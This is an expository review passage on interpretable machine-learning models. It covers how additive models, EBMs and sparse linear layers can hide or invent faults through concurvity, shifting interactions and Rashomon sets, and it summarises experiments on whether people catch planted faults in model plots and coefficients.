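The COMPAS data, on defendants in one Florida county, have only six features. Race has a strong effect on the predicted risk of reoffending in the spline model but almost none in EBM-BF. Predicted risk rises steeply with a defendant's length of stay in the spline model, while length of stay has no effect in FLAM. The three models' AUCs lie between 0.742 and 0.745, and each varies by about 0.015 across random splits of the data, so accuracy is not a basis for choosing which model to believe.

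The algorithms also differ in whether they show known faults in the data, such as imputed values. In the version of the MIMIC data that Chang and colleagues used, missing P/F ratios were replaced with the average, 332, and EBM and FLAM both learned a sharp drop in risk there. A spline cannot bend that quickly, so its curve dips between about 300 and 600, which understates the risk of patients who really have such values. Someone reading the spline model would see a smooth curve and have no reason to ask about missing data. The pneumonia age curve also lost its jumps when analysts used smoother curves.

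However, sharp detail can be an artifact of the algorithm. For systolic blood pressure, the tree-based models show dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to treatment thresholds and criticize Spline and FLAM for missing them. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth spline, EBM and XGB still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Treatment can't have caused those, so the algorithm may be responsible for at least part of the dips in the real data.

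This weakens the paper's recommendation of tree-based models, since detecting such anomalies is one of the six criteria in its overall ranking. EBM, which co-author Caruana helped develop, came first in that ranking, just ahead of XGB.

### What a sparse model leaves out

EBM uses each feature in turn to reduce the model's remaining error. EBM-BF always picks the feature that reduces the error most, so it gives little weight to features that are weak or overlap with a stronger one. Chang and colleagues call a model that relies on few features, as EBM-BF does, sparse. On COMPAS and on census data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, EBM shows clear effects of race and sex, while EBM-BF shows little or no effect of either.

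A sparse algorithm can put the whole racial pattern into the postcode curve and leave the race curve flat, as in the earlier example where ethnicity had a coefficient of exactly zero. The model then lacks the term that would have prompted a reader to question it, although people often recommend sparse models because they have fewer terms to read.

A sparse model can also do harm directly, by ignoring a feature that matters only for a small group. The evidence for this is mixed. On COMPAS, the sparse model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the error was 2.3% lower for the 11 Native Americans. On the census data, the sparse model was about 5% worse for nearly everyone, so it was not an equally accurate alternative.

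Removing race from the ordinary EBM on the census data raised the error by only 0.15% overall and 0.02% for white people, but by 5.6% for the 311 Native Americans. The paper gives no error margins for these differences, and 311 people is a small group.

Such a loss would barely change overall accuracy, because the 31 Asian defendants make up 0.5% of the COMPAS data. A 6.5% increase in their error therefore raises total error by about 0.03%.

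### Concurvity

An algorithm's inductive bias matters most where the data don't determine the curves. Linear coefficients are unstable when some features are nearly identical. Additive models have a broader version of this problem, called concurvity, in which some curve of one feature can be reproduced, exactly or nearly, by adding up curves of other features.

Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give an example with two features. Let x₁ follow a bell curve around zero, let x₂ be its absolute value, and let the outcome equal x₂. One could think of x₁ as the difference between a patient's temperature and normal, and of x₂ as the size of that difference in either direction. For any number a, these two curves predict the outcome perfectly:

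f₁(x₁) = a|x₁|

f₂(x₂) = (1 − a)x₂

With a = 0, only x₂ matters, and with a = 1, x₂ has no effect. With a = 3, the second curve is −2x₂, so a reader would conclude that larger deviations from normal are good for the patient. More data would not help to choose between these models, because they all make identical predictions. The usual check for multicollinearity would not detect the problem either. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero because high and low temperatures cancel out, so the variance inflation factor is 1, its lowest possible value.

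Zhang and colleagues describe the general case as adding a multiple of some curve to one feature's effect and subtracting the matching curves from the others. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the separate effects in an additive model are not identifiable under concurvity.

In real data the match is usually approximate, so one version fits slightly better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, where X₅ is the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. A model given the three correct features had an average error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ raised the error to 0.539, but repeated runs of a single model also varied by about 0.01, so an analyst could easily end up with the second model. A reader would then be studying the curve for X₃,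 which has no direct effect on the outcome.

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty to reduce concurvity. During training, the algorithm minimises

prediction error + λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

where the average runs over all pairs of features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on neural additive models, which use a small neural network to draw each curve. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the average correlation between curves fell from about 0.2 to 0.05, and the test error rose by about 10%. Without the penalty, the curves for a district's population and its number of households had largely cancelled each other out. With it, both became small.

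Siems and colleagues present this as a gain in interpretability, and the curves did vary less between training runs. But the cancelling curves may have reflected a real effect. A district with more households for the same population has fewer people per home, which could well affect prices. The higher error suggests that the penalty removed some real information, though not necessarily from this pair of features.

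The penalty also pushes the model to use one overlapping feature instead of another. When two features were identical, the penalised model used one or the other roughly at random. If the two were race and neighbourhood, the race curve could be flat, as with EBM-BF. Siems and colleagues note that their penalty does not directly enforce sparsity, and they leave its effect on fairness to future work. Zhang and colleagues add that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other in non-linear ways. When they simulated an outcome based on the smaller of two features' values, the penalty lowered the correlation between the curves but did not separate the features' contributions.

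Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, fitted additive models to Californian house prices with four very different methods, ranging from boosted trees to neural networks. The curves for median income agreed over the whole range. The curves for other features agreed where data were plentiful and diverged at the extremes. Average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine their combined effect but not their separate curves. Di Cecco warns that agreement on these two features arises partly because all the methods tend to produce smooth curves. Comparing two or more algorithms is still an easy and useful check, because a curve that changes with the algorithm is weak evidence about the data.

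### Effects that move into interactions

Additive models with terms for pairs of features have another source of ambiguity. Suppose that two drugs are harmless separately but raise a patient's risk score by 1 when taken together. These three models all make exactly those predictions:

| | Effect of drug A | Effect of drug B | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 for both drugs |
| Model 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 for either drug or both |
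| Model 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 for A alone, +2 for both |

Someone who reads only the single-drug effects would call drug A harmless, harmful or protective, depending on the model. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the problem with similar examples and proposes a standard form. The procedure moves the average of each row and column of the pair term into the single-feature effects, repeating this until every average is zero. The predictions do not change, and the pair term keeps only what the single-feature effects cannot express.

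The averages depend on which patients are in the data. If half the patients take drug B, independently of drug A, then in the standard form drug A adds 0.5 to the score. If only a tenth take drug B, drug A adds 0.1. Both are fair descriptions of a drug that is dangerous only in combination, but a reader needs to know which patients the average covers.

On the COMPAS data, purification changed the size of some single-feature effects and occasionally their sign. On the California housing data, the unpurified pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification corrected this. The problem is smaller for EBMs with pairs, which fit the single-feature curves before the pair terms. In one such model of deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the age curve but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure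 of kidney function.

### The set of good models

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described how different models can be equally accurate on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts Breiman's argument that two statisticians can fit models to the same data, find that both models pass the standard checks, and still reach different conclusions about how nature works.

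The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is close to the best achievable:

{ f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

L is the loss on the training data, including any penalty for complexity, and ε is a small tolerance. ε typically corresponds to a drop in accuracy of 1–3%, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

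Readable models in such a set can rely on different features. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict loan defaults. It measures how much each model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature's values and recording the increase in loss. Scrambling the share of available credit that a borrower had used raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23%. It made no difference to an additive risk model, for which recent credit enquiries mattered more. The two models had AUCs of 0.801 and 0.806.

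Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, developed a way to explore the whole set for additive models with step-shaped curves. Let ω be the list of all step heights and ω* the best list. Near the best model, the loss increases by about

½(ω − ω*)ᵀH(ω − ω*)

where H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Limiting this increase to ε gives an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. It is long in directions where the data say little, such as raising one curve while lowering a near-copy. Zhong and colleagues start from this shape and adjust it to fill as much of the true set as possible. In most of their experiments, the set contained models with a loss up to 1% above the best.

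One use of the set of good models is to find the range of a feature's possible importance. In a diabetes dataset, glucose was important in every good model, so that finding does not depend on which one an analyst fits. Another use is to find a model whose curve has a particular shape. The blood pressure curve in the same dataset has a jump at about 60. A user who wants the curve to fall steadily can get a good model with that shape in 0.04 seconds. The researchers also looked for a model in which the steps on either side of the jump were level, but the set contained none, and the closest model kept a small jump.

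They also examined a deep dip at a P/F ratio of about 330 in the MIMIC data. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump at that point, and some of the others had an upward one. Zhong and colleagues suspect the models differ because the bin holds only 0.012% of the patients, so its height hardly affects the loss. However, Chang and colleagues found the trace of imputed averages at almost exactly the same place. A bin full of imputed values should hold many patients, so the tiny bin is probably next to it. Sampling the set shows how firmly the data determine a jump but not what caused it, and a user who smoothed out the whole region as noise could erase the sign of a real fault.

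The more recent *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds sets that span several model classes and their settings, which gives a user even more models to choose from.

### Choosing a model by how it looks

Rudin and colleagues see this variety mainly as an advantage. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model because they can see flaws in it. With the whole set available, a doctor can pick a model that agrees with medical knowledge and lose almost no accuracy. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest giving experts several solutions instead of one.

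This works well when the oddity is a false alarm, meaning that nothing is wrong with the model's predictions. In the temperature example, a doctor who rejects the model with a = 3 and takes the one with a = 0 gets rid of an absurd curve without changing the predictions.

The same choice can hide a real fault. Suppose a doctor rejects a pneumonia model in which asthma lowers the risk, and picks an equally accurate one in which the asthma curve is flat and related features account for the effect instead, as wheezing did in the earlier example. If the two models make nearly the same predictions, asthmatics are in as much danger as before, but no curve shows it. Searching for models that are both accurate and plausible makes this outcome more likely, because a model fits the hospital's data better if it reproduces the effect of intensive care.

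If the models do make different predictions, the tolerance may be too coarse to protect the people affected. With the COMPAS figures, a model could stay within a tolerance of 1% of the loss even if the average loss for the 31 Asian defendants rose from 0.47 to 1.6, provided that everyone else's stayed the same. The probability that the model typically gives to what these defendants actually did would drop from about 63% to 19%. An effect may therefore be important even if a good model exists without it.

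Readers also differ in which models they prefer. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) used 92 EBMs that predict demand for shared bicycles with comparable accuracy. The models differed in which features they left out, how fine their steps were, how many pair terms they had, and whether some curves had to move in only one direction. In an experiment with 108 people, an algorithm learned which models suited each participant in one group, and chose different models for different people. The insights these participants drew from their models did not differ significantly in quality from those of a control group. The experiment was about understanding, so it doesn't show whether people preferred models that concealed something. But two managers in the same company could inspect different curves and each believe they had checked "the" model.

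An expert can use the set of equally accurate models more safely by treating a request for a different coefficient as a test. If asthma doesn't raise the predicted risk in any of these models, the data contain a strong pattern that conflicts with medical knowledge, and somebody should find out why before changing anything. If asthma does raise the risk in one of them, the expert can compare that model's predictions for asthmatics with those of the model they rejected. Near-identical predictions would mean that the effect has only moved to other coefficients.

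Keeping the rejected models on record also helps. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) proposes reporting a "hacking interval", the smallest and largest values a coefficient can take across all the analyses a reasonable researcher might choose. For race in the COMPAS data, even the few algorithms that Chang and colleagues tried would give a range from almost no effect to a strong one, but someone shown only the EBM-BF model would see a nearly flat curve.

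## Experiments on whether people notice faults

Case reports cannot show what share of a model's faults readers find, but experimenters can measure this by planting faults themselves.

### Faults planted in income data

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then built several of these problems into a dataset from the 1994 American census. A model trained on it had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate careless handling of missing values. A model trained on these data learns that the chance of a high income jumps at exactly 38.

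Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a finished model. Six had an EBM with its curves, and the other five had a boosted-tree model, which nobody can read directly, with SHAP explanations. All eleven received a tutorial and answered questions that touched on each fault.

| Fault | Form it took in the data | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled with the average | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
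| Redundant features | Education present as a category and again as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60 and so on | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees under three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |

Participants therefore noticed these faults in 11 of 44 possible cases (25%). The test was easier than a real inspection because the researchers asked directly about the relation between income and each affected feature, and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Someone inspecting a new model would not be told which features to consider. Despite missing most of the faults, participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

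However, when the researchers asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work on current data after an adjustment for inflation, ten of the 11 participants saw the problem. A data scientist can spot that problem through general caution about old data, without studying a curve.

Of the four faults in the table, only the spike at 38 is clearly a spurious pattern. Redundant features and duplicate categories mainly split an effect into parts that each look less important, and arbitrary categories blur it.

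Kaur and colleagues do not say how many of the four people who noticed the spike were using the EBM, and groups of six and five would be too small for a useful comparison. But participants' remarks show that a readable model did not stop everyone from accepting the fault. One EBM user saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect, did not know why, and decided it "makes sense". This person also said the tool's transparency made them trust it more. A SHAP user checked the age pattern with a separate statistical test, found the two agreed, and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The two were bound to agree because the researchers had planted the fault in the data.

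Nori and Caruana, who develop EBMs, are among the paper's authors, so the poor result is unlikely to reflect hostility to readable models.

### Doubts that did not change the decision

The same team then surveyed 197 people with some machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real plots. For the others, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the summary plots and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Anyone who compared the result with common knowledge should have objected.

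The scrambled names made people less confident that the model was reasonable. Among those who saw them, EBM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. EBM users also read the plots more accurately and found the task less demanding. These results support the claim that readable models are easier to check than opaque models with post hoc explanations.

However, these doubts had no measurable effect on whether people would use the model. Those who saw scrambled names rated it about as ready for deployment as those who saw the real ones, and few people in any group wrote down a suspicion. Across the whole survey, 18% rated its readiness low, 14% were neutral, and about two thirds were in favour.

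Many participants did not understand the plots. The researchers asked them to explain the axis that shows how much a feature contributes to the prediction. For plots of a single feature, 2% gave an accurate explanation and another 8% a partly accurate one. About 43% roughly repeated the axis label, and 48% got it wrong, often because they mistook the contribution for the prediction itself. JPMorgan's specialists had similar trouble understanding the size of a logistic model's effects.

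People can see a spike without understanding the units, though. One participant with only two months' experience worried that the jump in the late thirties described a very specific group of people, who would soon be older. Another, with four years' experience, saw no signs of a problem in the scrambled EBM plots. Some participants explained odd patterns away, as the reviewers in Münster had noticed themselves doing. One defended a positive effect of being widowed by saying that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets.

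### Quick answers from ready-made plots

Ready-made plots may also encourage people to stop thinking early. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) divided 119 machine learning practitioners into five groups and gave them the income data, again with the false ages and the redundant education feature. The control group had a boosted-tree model without built-in explanations, so its members had to find or write code to see what the model was doing, though they could ask for hints. Two groups had static plots, and two had interactive dashboards, one from Microsoft and one from Google. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions.

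| Group | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| EBM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Dashboard for an EBM | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

The paper's main result is that people with the tools were "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points. In relative terms, SHAP users gave 28% fewer correct answers than the control group, and users of the EBM plots gave 25% fewer.

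The scores look even worse when compared with guessing. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so a person choosing at random would score 40% on average. People with the tools mostly avoided the implausible option, so they were not choosing at random. They were misled by wrong answers that looked plausible, either because the plot suggested them at first glance or because they matched a common belief about income. Such answers made up 55 of the 120 answers from the EBM plot group, compared with 44 of 125 from the control group.

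The questions were about what the model does, such as why it had misclassified a particular person, so the scores do not measure how many people found the false ages or the redundant feature. Participants separately rated how likely the data was to contain these two kinds of error, and those who answered more questions correctly tended to suspect more errors (a correlation of 0.30).

The reason the control group did better is unclear. Its members worked with a different model, used about twice as many hints as people with static plots, and more often read documentation and wrote code. Some hints led to the same kind of information that the other groups saw immediately. The experiment suggests that people understand a model better if they have to work out its behaviour, but it does not show that the plots themselves mislead. EBM users did about as badly as SHAP users, so a readable model gave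 no clear advantage on these questions.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

The largest set of experiments tested whether people who use a model's predictions are better at overruling a bad one when they can see how the model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

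Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predicted price for each flat. In each group, half had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and half had one with eight. The researchers built the two models to give the same price for all but one of the test flats, so any difference between the groups on the flats with matching prices must come from how the researchers presented the model.

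In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then priced 12 more. For each of the 12, participants with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own price. The last two flats had unusual layouts that the model overpriced. The stranger one was an invented flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom, which is far too much if the floor area stays the same.

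| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's price, ordinary flats | Own price for the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|
| Two coefficients | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight coefficients | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, no coefficients | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, no coefficients | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. On average, they valued the flat at about $125,000 more than people who did not see the coefficients.

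The other unusual flat was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the researchers knew what it had sold for. People who saw the coefficients ended up further from that price than people who did not. All the groups that had a model did worse on this flat than a fifth group that priced it without one. On ordinary flats, the model reduced the average error from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000. Seeing the coefficients did not make people follow these helpful predictions more closely.

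A second experiment, with 750 new participants, used the same flats with all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The result for the three-bathroom flat was the same.

For the third experiment, the researchers changed the order of events. About 1,000 people first priced all 12 flats alone. Only then did they see the model and revise their prices. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight that each person gave to the model's advice:

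weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model price of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the model's advice a weight of 0.4. With this procedure, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's prices for the two unusual flats about as well as people who did not.

The researchers collected all the first prices in advance because, in a small pilot experiment, people who saw two coefficients had begun to price new flats much as the model would, before they saw the model's price. They had apparently learned the model's way of valuing flats, so people who can read a model's coefficients may learn the bad ones too.

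In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model without first having to guess the price it would predict. Half saw a message that marked the unusual flats as possible outliers. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients valued the three-bathroom flat at $1.43 million, and the others at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups valued it at $1.27 million.

All four experiments test whether people catch a bad prediction, not a bad coefficient. Nobody asked participants whether $350,000 was a sensible value for a bathroom. A person could find that coefficient absurd and still accept the predicted price, or reject the price because the layout is strange without looking at the coefficient. The experiments therefore provide indirect evidence about coefficient inspection. They show that people who have a bad coefficient in front of them do not necessarily correct the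 errors it causes.

The researchers themselves could see from the coefficient that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design some of the unusual flats. They give this kind of checking as one reason to prefer readable models. They also worry that the eight-feature model's negative coefficient for total rooms may have looked like a mistake, although it only reflects correlations among the features. Participants who distrusted the model for that reason would have been mistaken.

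### Doctors reading risk curves

People who argue for transparency usually have a subject expert in mind, such as the doctor who objects to the asthma rule. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested 12 doctors at the University Hospital in Münster in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. A team at the hospital later reviewed all 85 plots of a readmission model.

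The 2020 model was an additive model with pair terms, trained on MIMIC data to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The researchers chose eight of its 68 plots: four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that clearly contradicted it over a relevant range of values. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about this type of model, then answered questions for each plot and decided whether they would keep it in the model.

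Participants read the plots well, correctly answering 83% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Guessing would have given 50%. Medical specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. The plots that contradicted medical knowledge were about as easy to read as the rest.

The doctors hardly agreed on which plots to keep or reject. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), where 1 means all raters agree and a value near 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce.

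This figure also limits how well the doctors can have separated the two kinds of plot. Suppose that each doctor rejects a contradictory plot with probability h and any other plot with probability f, and let p be the overall share of rejections. Then, roughly,

alpha = ((h − f) / 2)² / (p(1 − p))

If the doctors rejected every contradictory plot and kept all the others, alpha would be 1. If they rejected half the plots overall, an alpha of 0.01 would mean they rejected about 55% of the contradictory plots and 45% of the others. At the top of the confidence interval, the rates would still be only about 66% and 34%. Some doctors were stricter than others, which could hide a somewhat larger gap, but the doctors were still far from reliably detecting implausible curves.

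Hegselmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the doctors' different standards. Some kept most of the plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew. The 2020 result supports the later Münster team's suspicion that other reviewers would have removed different plots.

The experiment does not show which doctors judged correctly. Four plots were implausible, but nobody knows whether they were spurious. The researchers themselves found it hard to decide whether a plot contradicted medical knowledge.

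### Why people miss what they can see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is information overload, where a crowded display draws attention away from the flat's strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess at the model's price when they set their own price. People who saw two coefficients could guess the model's price more accurately, so when the model overpriced a flat, their guess was probably too high as well. People without coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen showed participants their own first price instead.

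Anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which omitted the guess. Information overload is consistent with the effect of the outlier message, which directed people's attention to the layout. But two coefficients are not much information, and in the first experiment people who saw eight coefficients set a lower, more sensible price than people who saw two.

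Visible arithmetic may also make a price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each come to more than a million dollars, and a participant who checks the arithmetic will find it correct. If so, the outlier message would work by giving people a reason to doubt the result. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers recorded the prices people gave and their confidence, but not what they looked at or how they reasoned.

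In their 2024 paper, Kaur and colleagues favour bounded rationality, a theory of how people decide with limited time, knowledge and attention. Under these limits, people often "satisfice", or settle for an answer that seems good enough, and a ready-made plot supplies one immediately. This would explain why the groups with static plots spent little time and effort and gave plausible wrong answers. It also fits the EBM user who accepted the spike at 38 despite being unable to explain it.

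The dashboards fit the theory less well. Their users also finished quickly but reported more effort than users of static plots. The researchers had predicted that interactive features would make people slow down and think. When this did not happen, they proposed that users had cut corners out of frustration, which they called a "surviving" mode. If both easy and difficult displays count as causes of satisficing, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute the theory.

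Overload and satisficing also lead to different advice. If people miss faults because they see too much, designers should hide the coefficients until someone asks for them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. If the cause is instead that the plots make the model seem easy to understand, designers should have people do more of the interpretation themselves.

Asking people for their own judgement first makes sense under either explanation. Coefficients did no measurable harm in the experiment where participants priced every flat before seeing the model. A doctor inspecting a risk model could write down the expected direction and rough size of each effect before looking at the curves. Participants in these experiments were not asked to do this for coefficients, but it would at least make it harder to invent a reason for an odd curve afterwards.

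### Flags, training and expertise

An advocate of transparency can reply that real reviewers could have help that the participants lacked. The outlier message is the best evidence for this. Among people who saw the coefficients, those who also saw the message valued the three-bathroom flat $160,000 lower. A program could generate such messages by looking for unusual combinations of features.

Flagging a bad coefficient is harder. The program that searched the MIMIC curves for abrupt changes at the average value worked because its developers already knew about that kind of fault. The asthma term's shape doesn't show that it is wrong, so a program would need medical knowledge to flag it. General warnings may not be enough either. When Adebayo and colleagues warned people that an image classifier might rely on spurious signals, the typical rating fell in only one of the groups.

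There is little evidence that training helps people notice faults. Most of these studies included instructions or a tutorial, but none compared people who had learned to look for faults with people who had not. Experience is a rough proxy for training. In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict whether people satisficed, though more experienced people were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that a plot suggested at first glance.

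Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, who thought aloud while using SHAP to explore a model of survival on the *Titanic*. Afterwards, novices answered 81% of ten questions correctly and experts 74%. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that experts were better at reading the plots.

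The two groups made different mistakes. Novices studied each plot closely and tended to treat it as the truth. One wrongly recalled that the plots gave men a better chance of survival than women, and thought that a passenger's prediction fitted this. Experts skimmed the plots and relied more on what they already believed. Some participants noticed outputs that pointed to overfitting on unusual passengers, but several experts blamed SHAP for such problems and trusted it less. Only two correctly traced them to the data and the model.

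A reader is less likely to make that last mistake with an additive model, because its curves are the model and there is no separate explanation method to blame. But Naqvi and colleagues did not test a readable model, and they describe no planted faults.

Their recruitment problems may also affect other studies of "practitioners". They abandoned a first round of recruits from public forums. Most of these recruits had scored well on a test of AI knowledge but turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and to be using generative AI during the sessions. The 2020 survey and the 2024 experiment also recruited partly through social media and screened people by their own ratings of their experience, so some participants may have been less skilled than they said.

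Subject expertise should help most with patterns that look odd only to a specialist, such as the fall in risk at very high creatinine. A reader needs no special training to doubt that incomes jump at 38 and fall back at 39, yet seven of 11 data scientists accepted that pattern. The doctors in Münster had the relevant knowledge and read the curves well, but they disagreed about which ones to reject.

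None of these five studies gave subject experts a model with known spurious coefficients and measured both hits and false alarms. The study that planted faults in income data counted hits, but its participants were data scientists, and anyone who voiced suspicion about every feature would have been credited with finding every planted fault. The doctors had the right expertise for their model, but nobody knew which of its curves were spurious.

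A better test would give doctors a model with both planted faults and valid terms that look wrong, such as the point for aspirin in the TIMI score, without telling them how many of each it contains. Some of the planted faults should have plausible coefficients, like the dangerous condition whose odds ratio shrank from 3.9 to 1.3 because hospitals treated it well. If doctors found the odd-looking faults but missed the normal-looking ones, better training in reading curves would do little to help them find the ones they missed.

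## Linear models built on neural network features

The models discussed so far use features that people had already named, such as age or asthma, but images and text do not come with such features. A reader would learn nothing from a coefficient for the brightness of one pixel, because that pixel can show a cat in one photograph and the sky in the next. Several groups have therefore used a neural network to turn each image or text into features, then fitted a linear model to those features.

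The linear part is as exact as any other linear model, but nobody can read the network that computes the features. A person or a program therefore has to work out what each feature responds to and name it. Unlike a data column called "asthma", whose intended meaning is known, a feature called "mentions of asthma" may have that name only because someone, or some program, looked at a few examples and guessed. If the guess is wrong, a reader can reason correctly about the coefficient and still reach the wrong conclusion.

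### Sparse final layers

Many neural networks already end in a linear layer, but it is usually too large to read. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, computes 2,048 features for each image. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and each class has its own coefficient for every feature, which makes about two million coefficients. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the network and replaced this layer with one in which most coefficients are zero. They fitted the new layer by minimising

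prediction error + λ × [α × (sum of |β|) + (1 − α)/2 × (sum of β²)]

Statisticians call this penalty the elastic net. The squared part, known as the ridge penalty, shrinks small coefficients less and less as they approach zero, so it rarely makes one exactly zero. Weak features drop out because of the absolute part, which pushes coefficients toward zero equally hard whatever their size. Wong and colleagues tried many values of λ and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough, and accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

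Reading only the largest coefficients of the original layer would have been misleading. One language model that classified sentences as positive or negative was 91.5% accurate with all its features but only 53.1% accurate with the top five, little better than guessing. With the sparse layer, the top five features were enough for 90.4% accuracy. In the original layer, one of the three features weighted most heavily toward positive sentences responded to negative words. It may have been a suppressor, a feature that cancels noise in other features.

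Wong and colleagues displayed each image feature as a computer-generated picture that makes the feature respond strongly, and each text feature as a cloud of the words that activate it most. They then tested whether people could use the pictures to predict the model's behaviour. Crowdworkers saw five features of an unnamed class with their coefficients, and chose which of three photographs the model thought most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing. For this test, Wong and colleagues used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the pictures for ordinary networks are often hard to make out. The sparse version of this network was only 57.7% accurate on ImageNet.

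The best evidence that readers can find faults this way comes from two models that flag toxic comments. Other researchers had already found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to stop doing so. When Wong and colleagues read the sparse layer of Debiased-BERT, they found that the bias had reversed. Identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity. They tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, and 74.4% of them passed as harmless, compared with 62.2% with the original layer. In the three examples they print, the score falls from just above the threshold to just below it, so the effect on a single comment may be small.

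In another experiment, crowdworkers looked for spurious patterns in image classifiers. For a feature that counted towards two classes, such as "marimba" and "ice lolly", they saw the three photographs from each class that activated it most. They said whether the six photographs had a common pattern, described it, and judged whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers counted patterns in the surroundings as spurious. Crowdworkers identified a common pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the original one. Some of the spurious patterns could change the model's prediction. For example, adding a chain-link fence to a photograph could change the prediction to "baseball player", and adding water could change it to "snorkel".

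These crowdworkers had help that an ordinary reader would lack, because the researchers picked the feature, chose the photographs and asked directly about a shared pattern. The crowdworkers also based their descriptions on only six photographs, and the feature may respond to something else in the rest of the collection.

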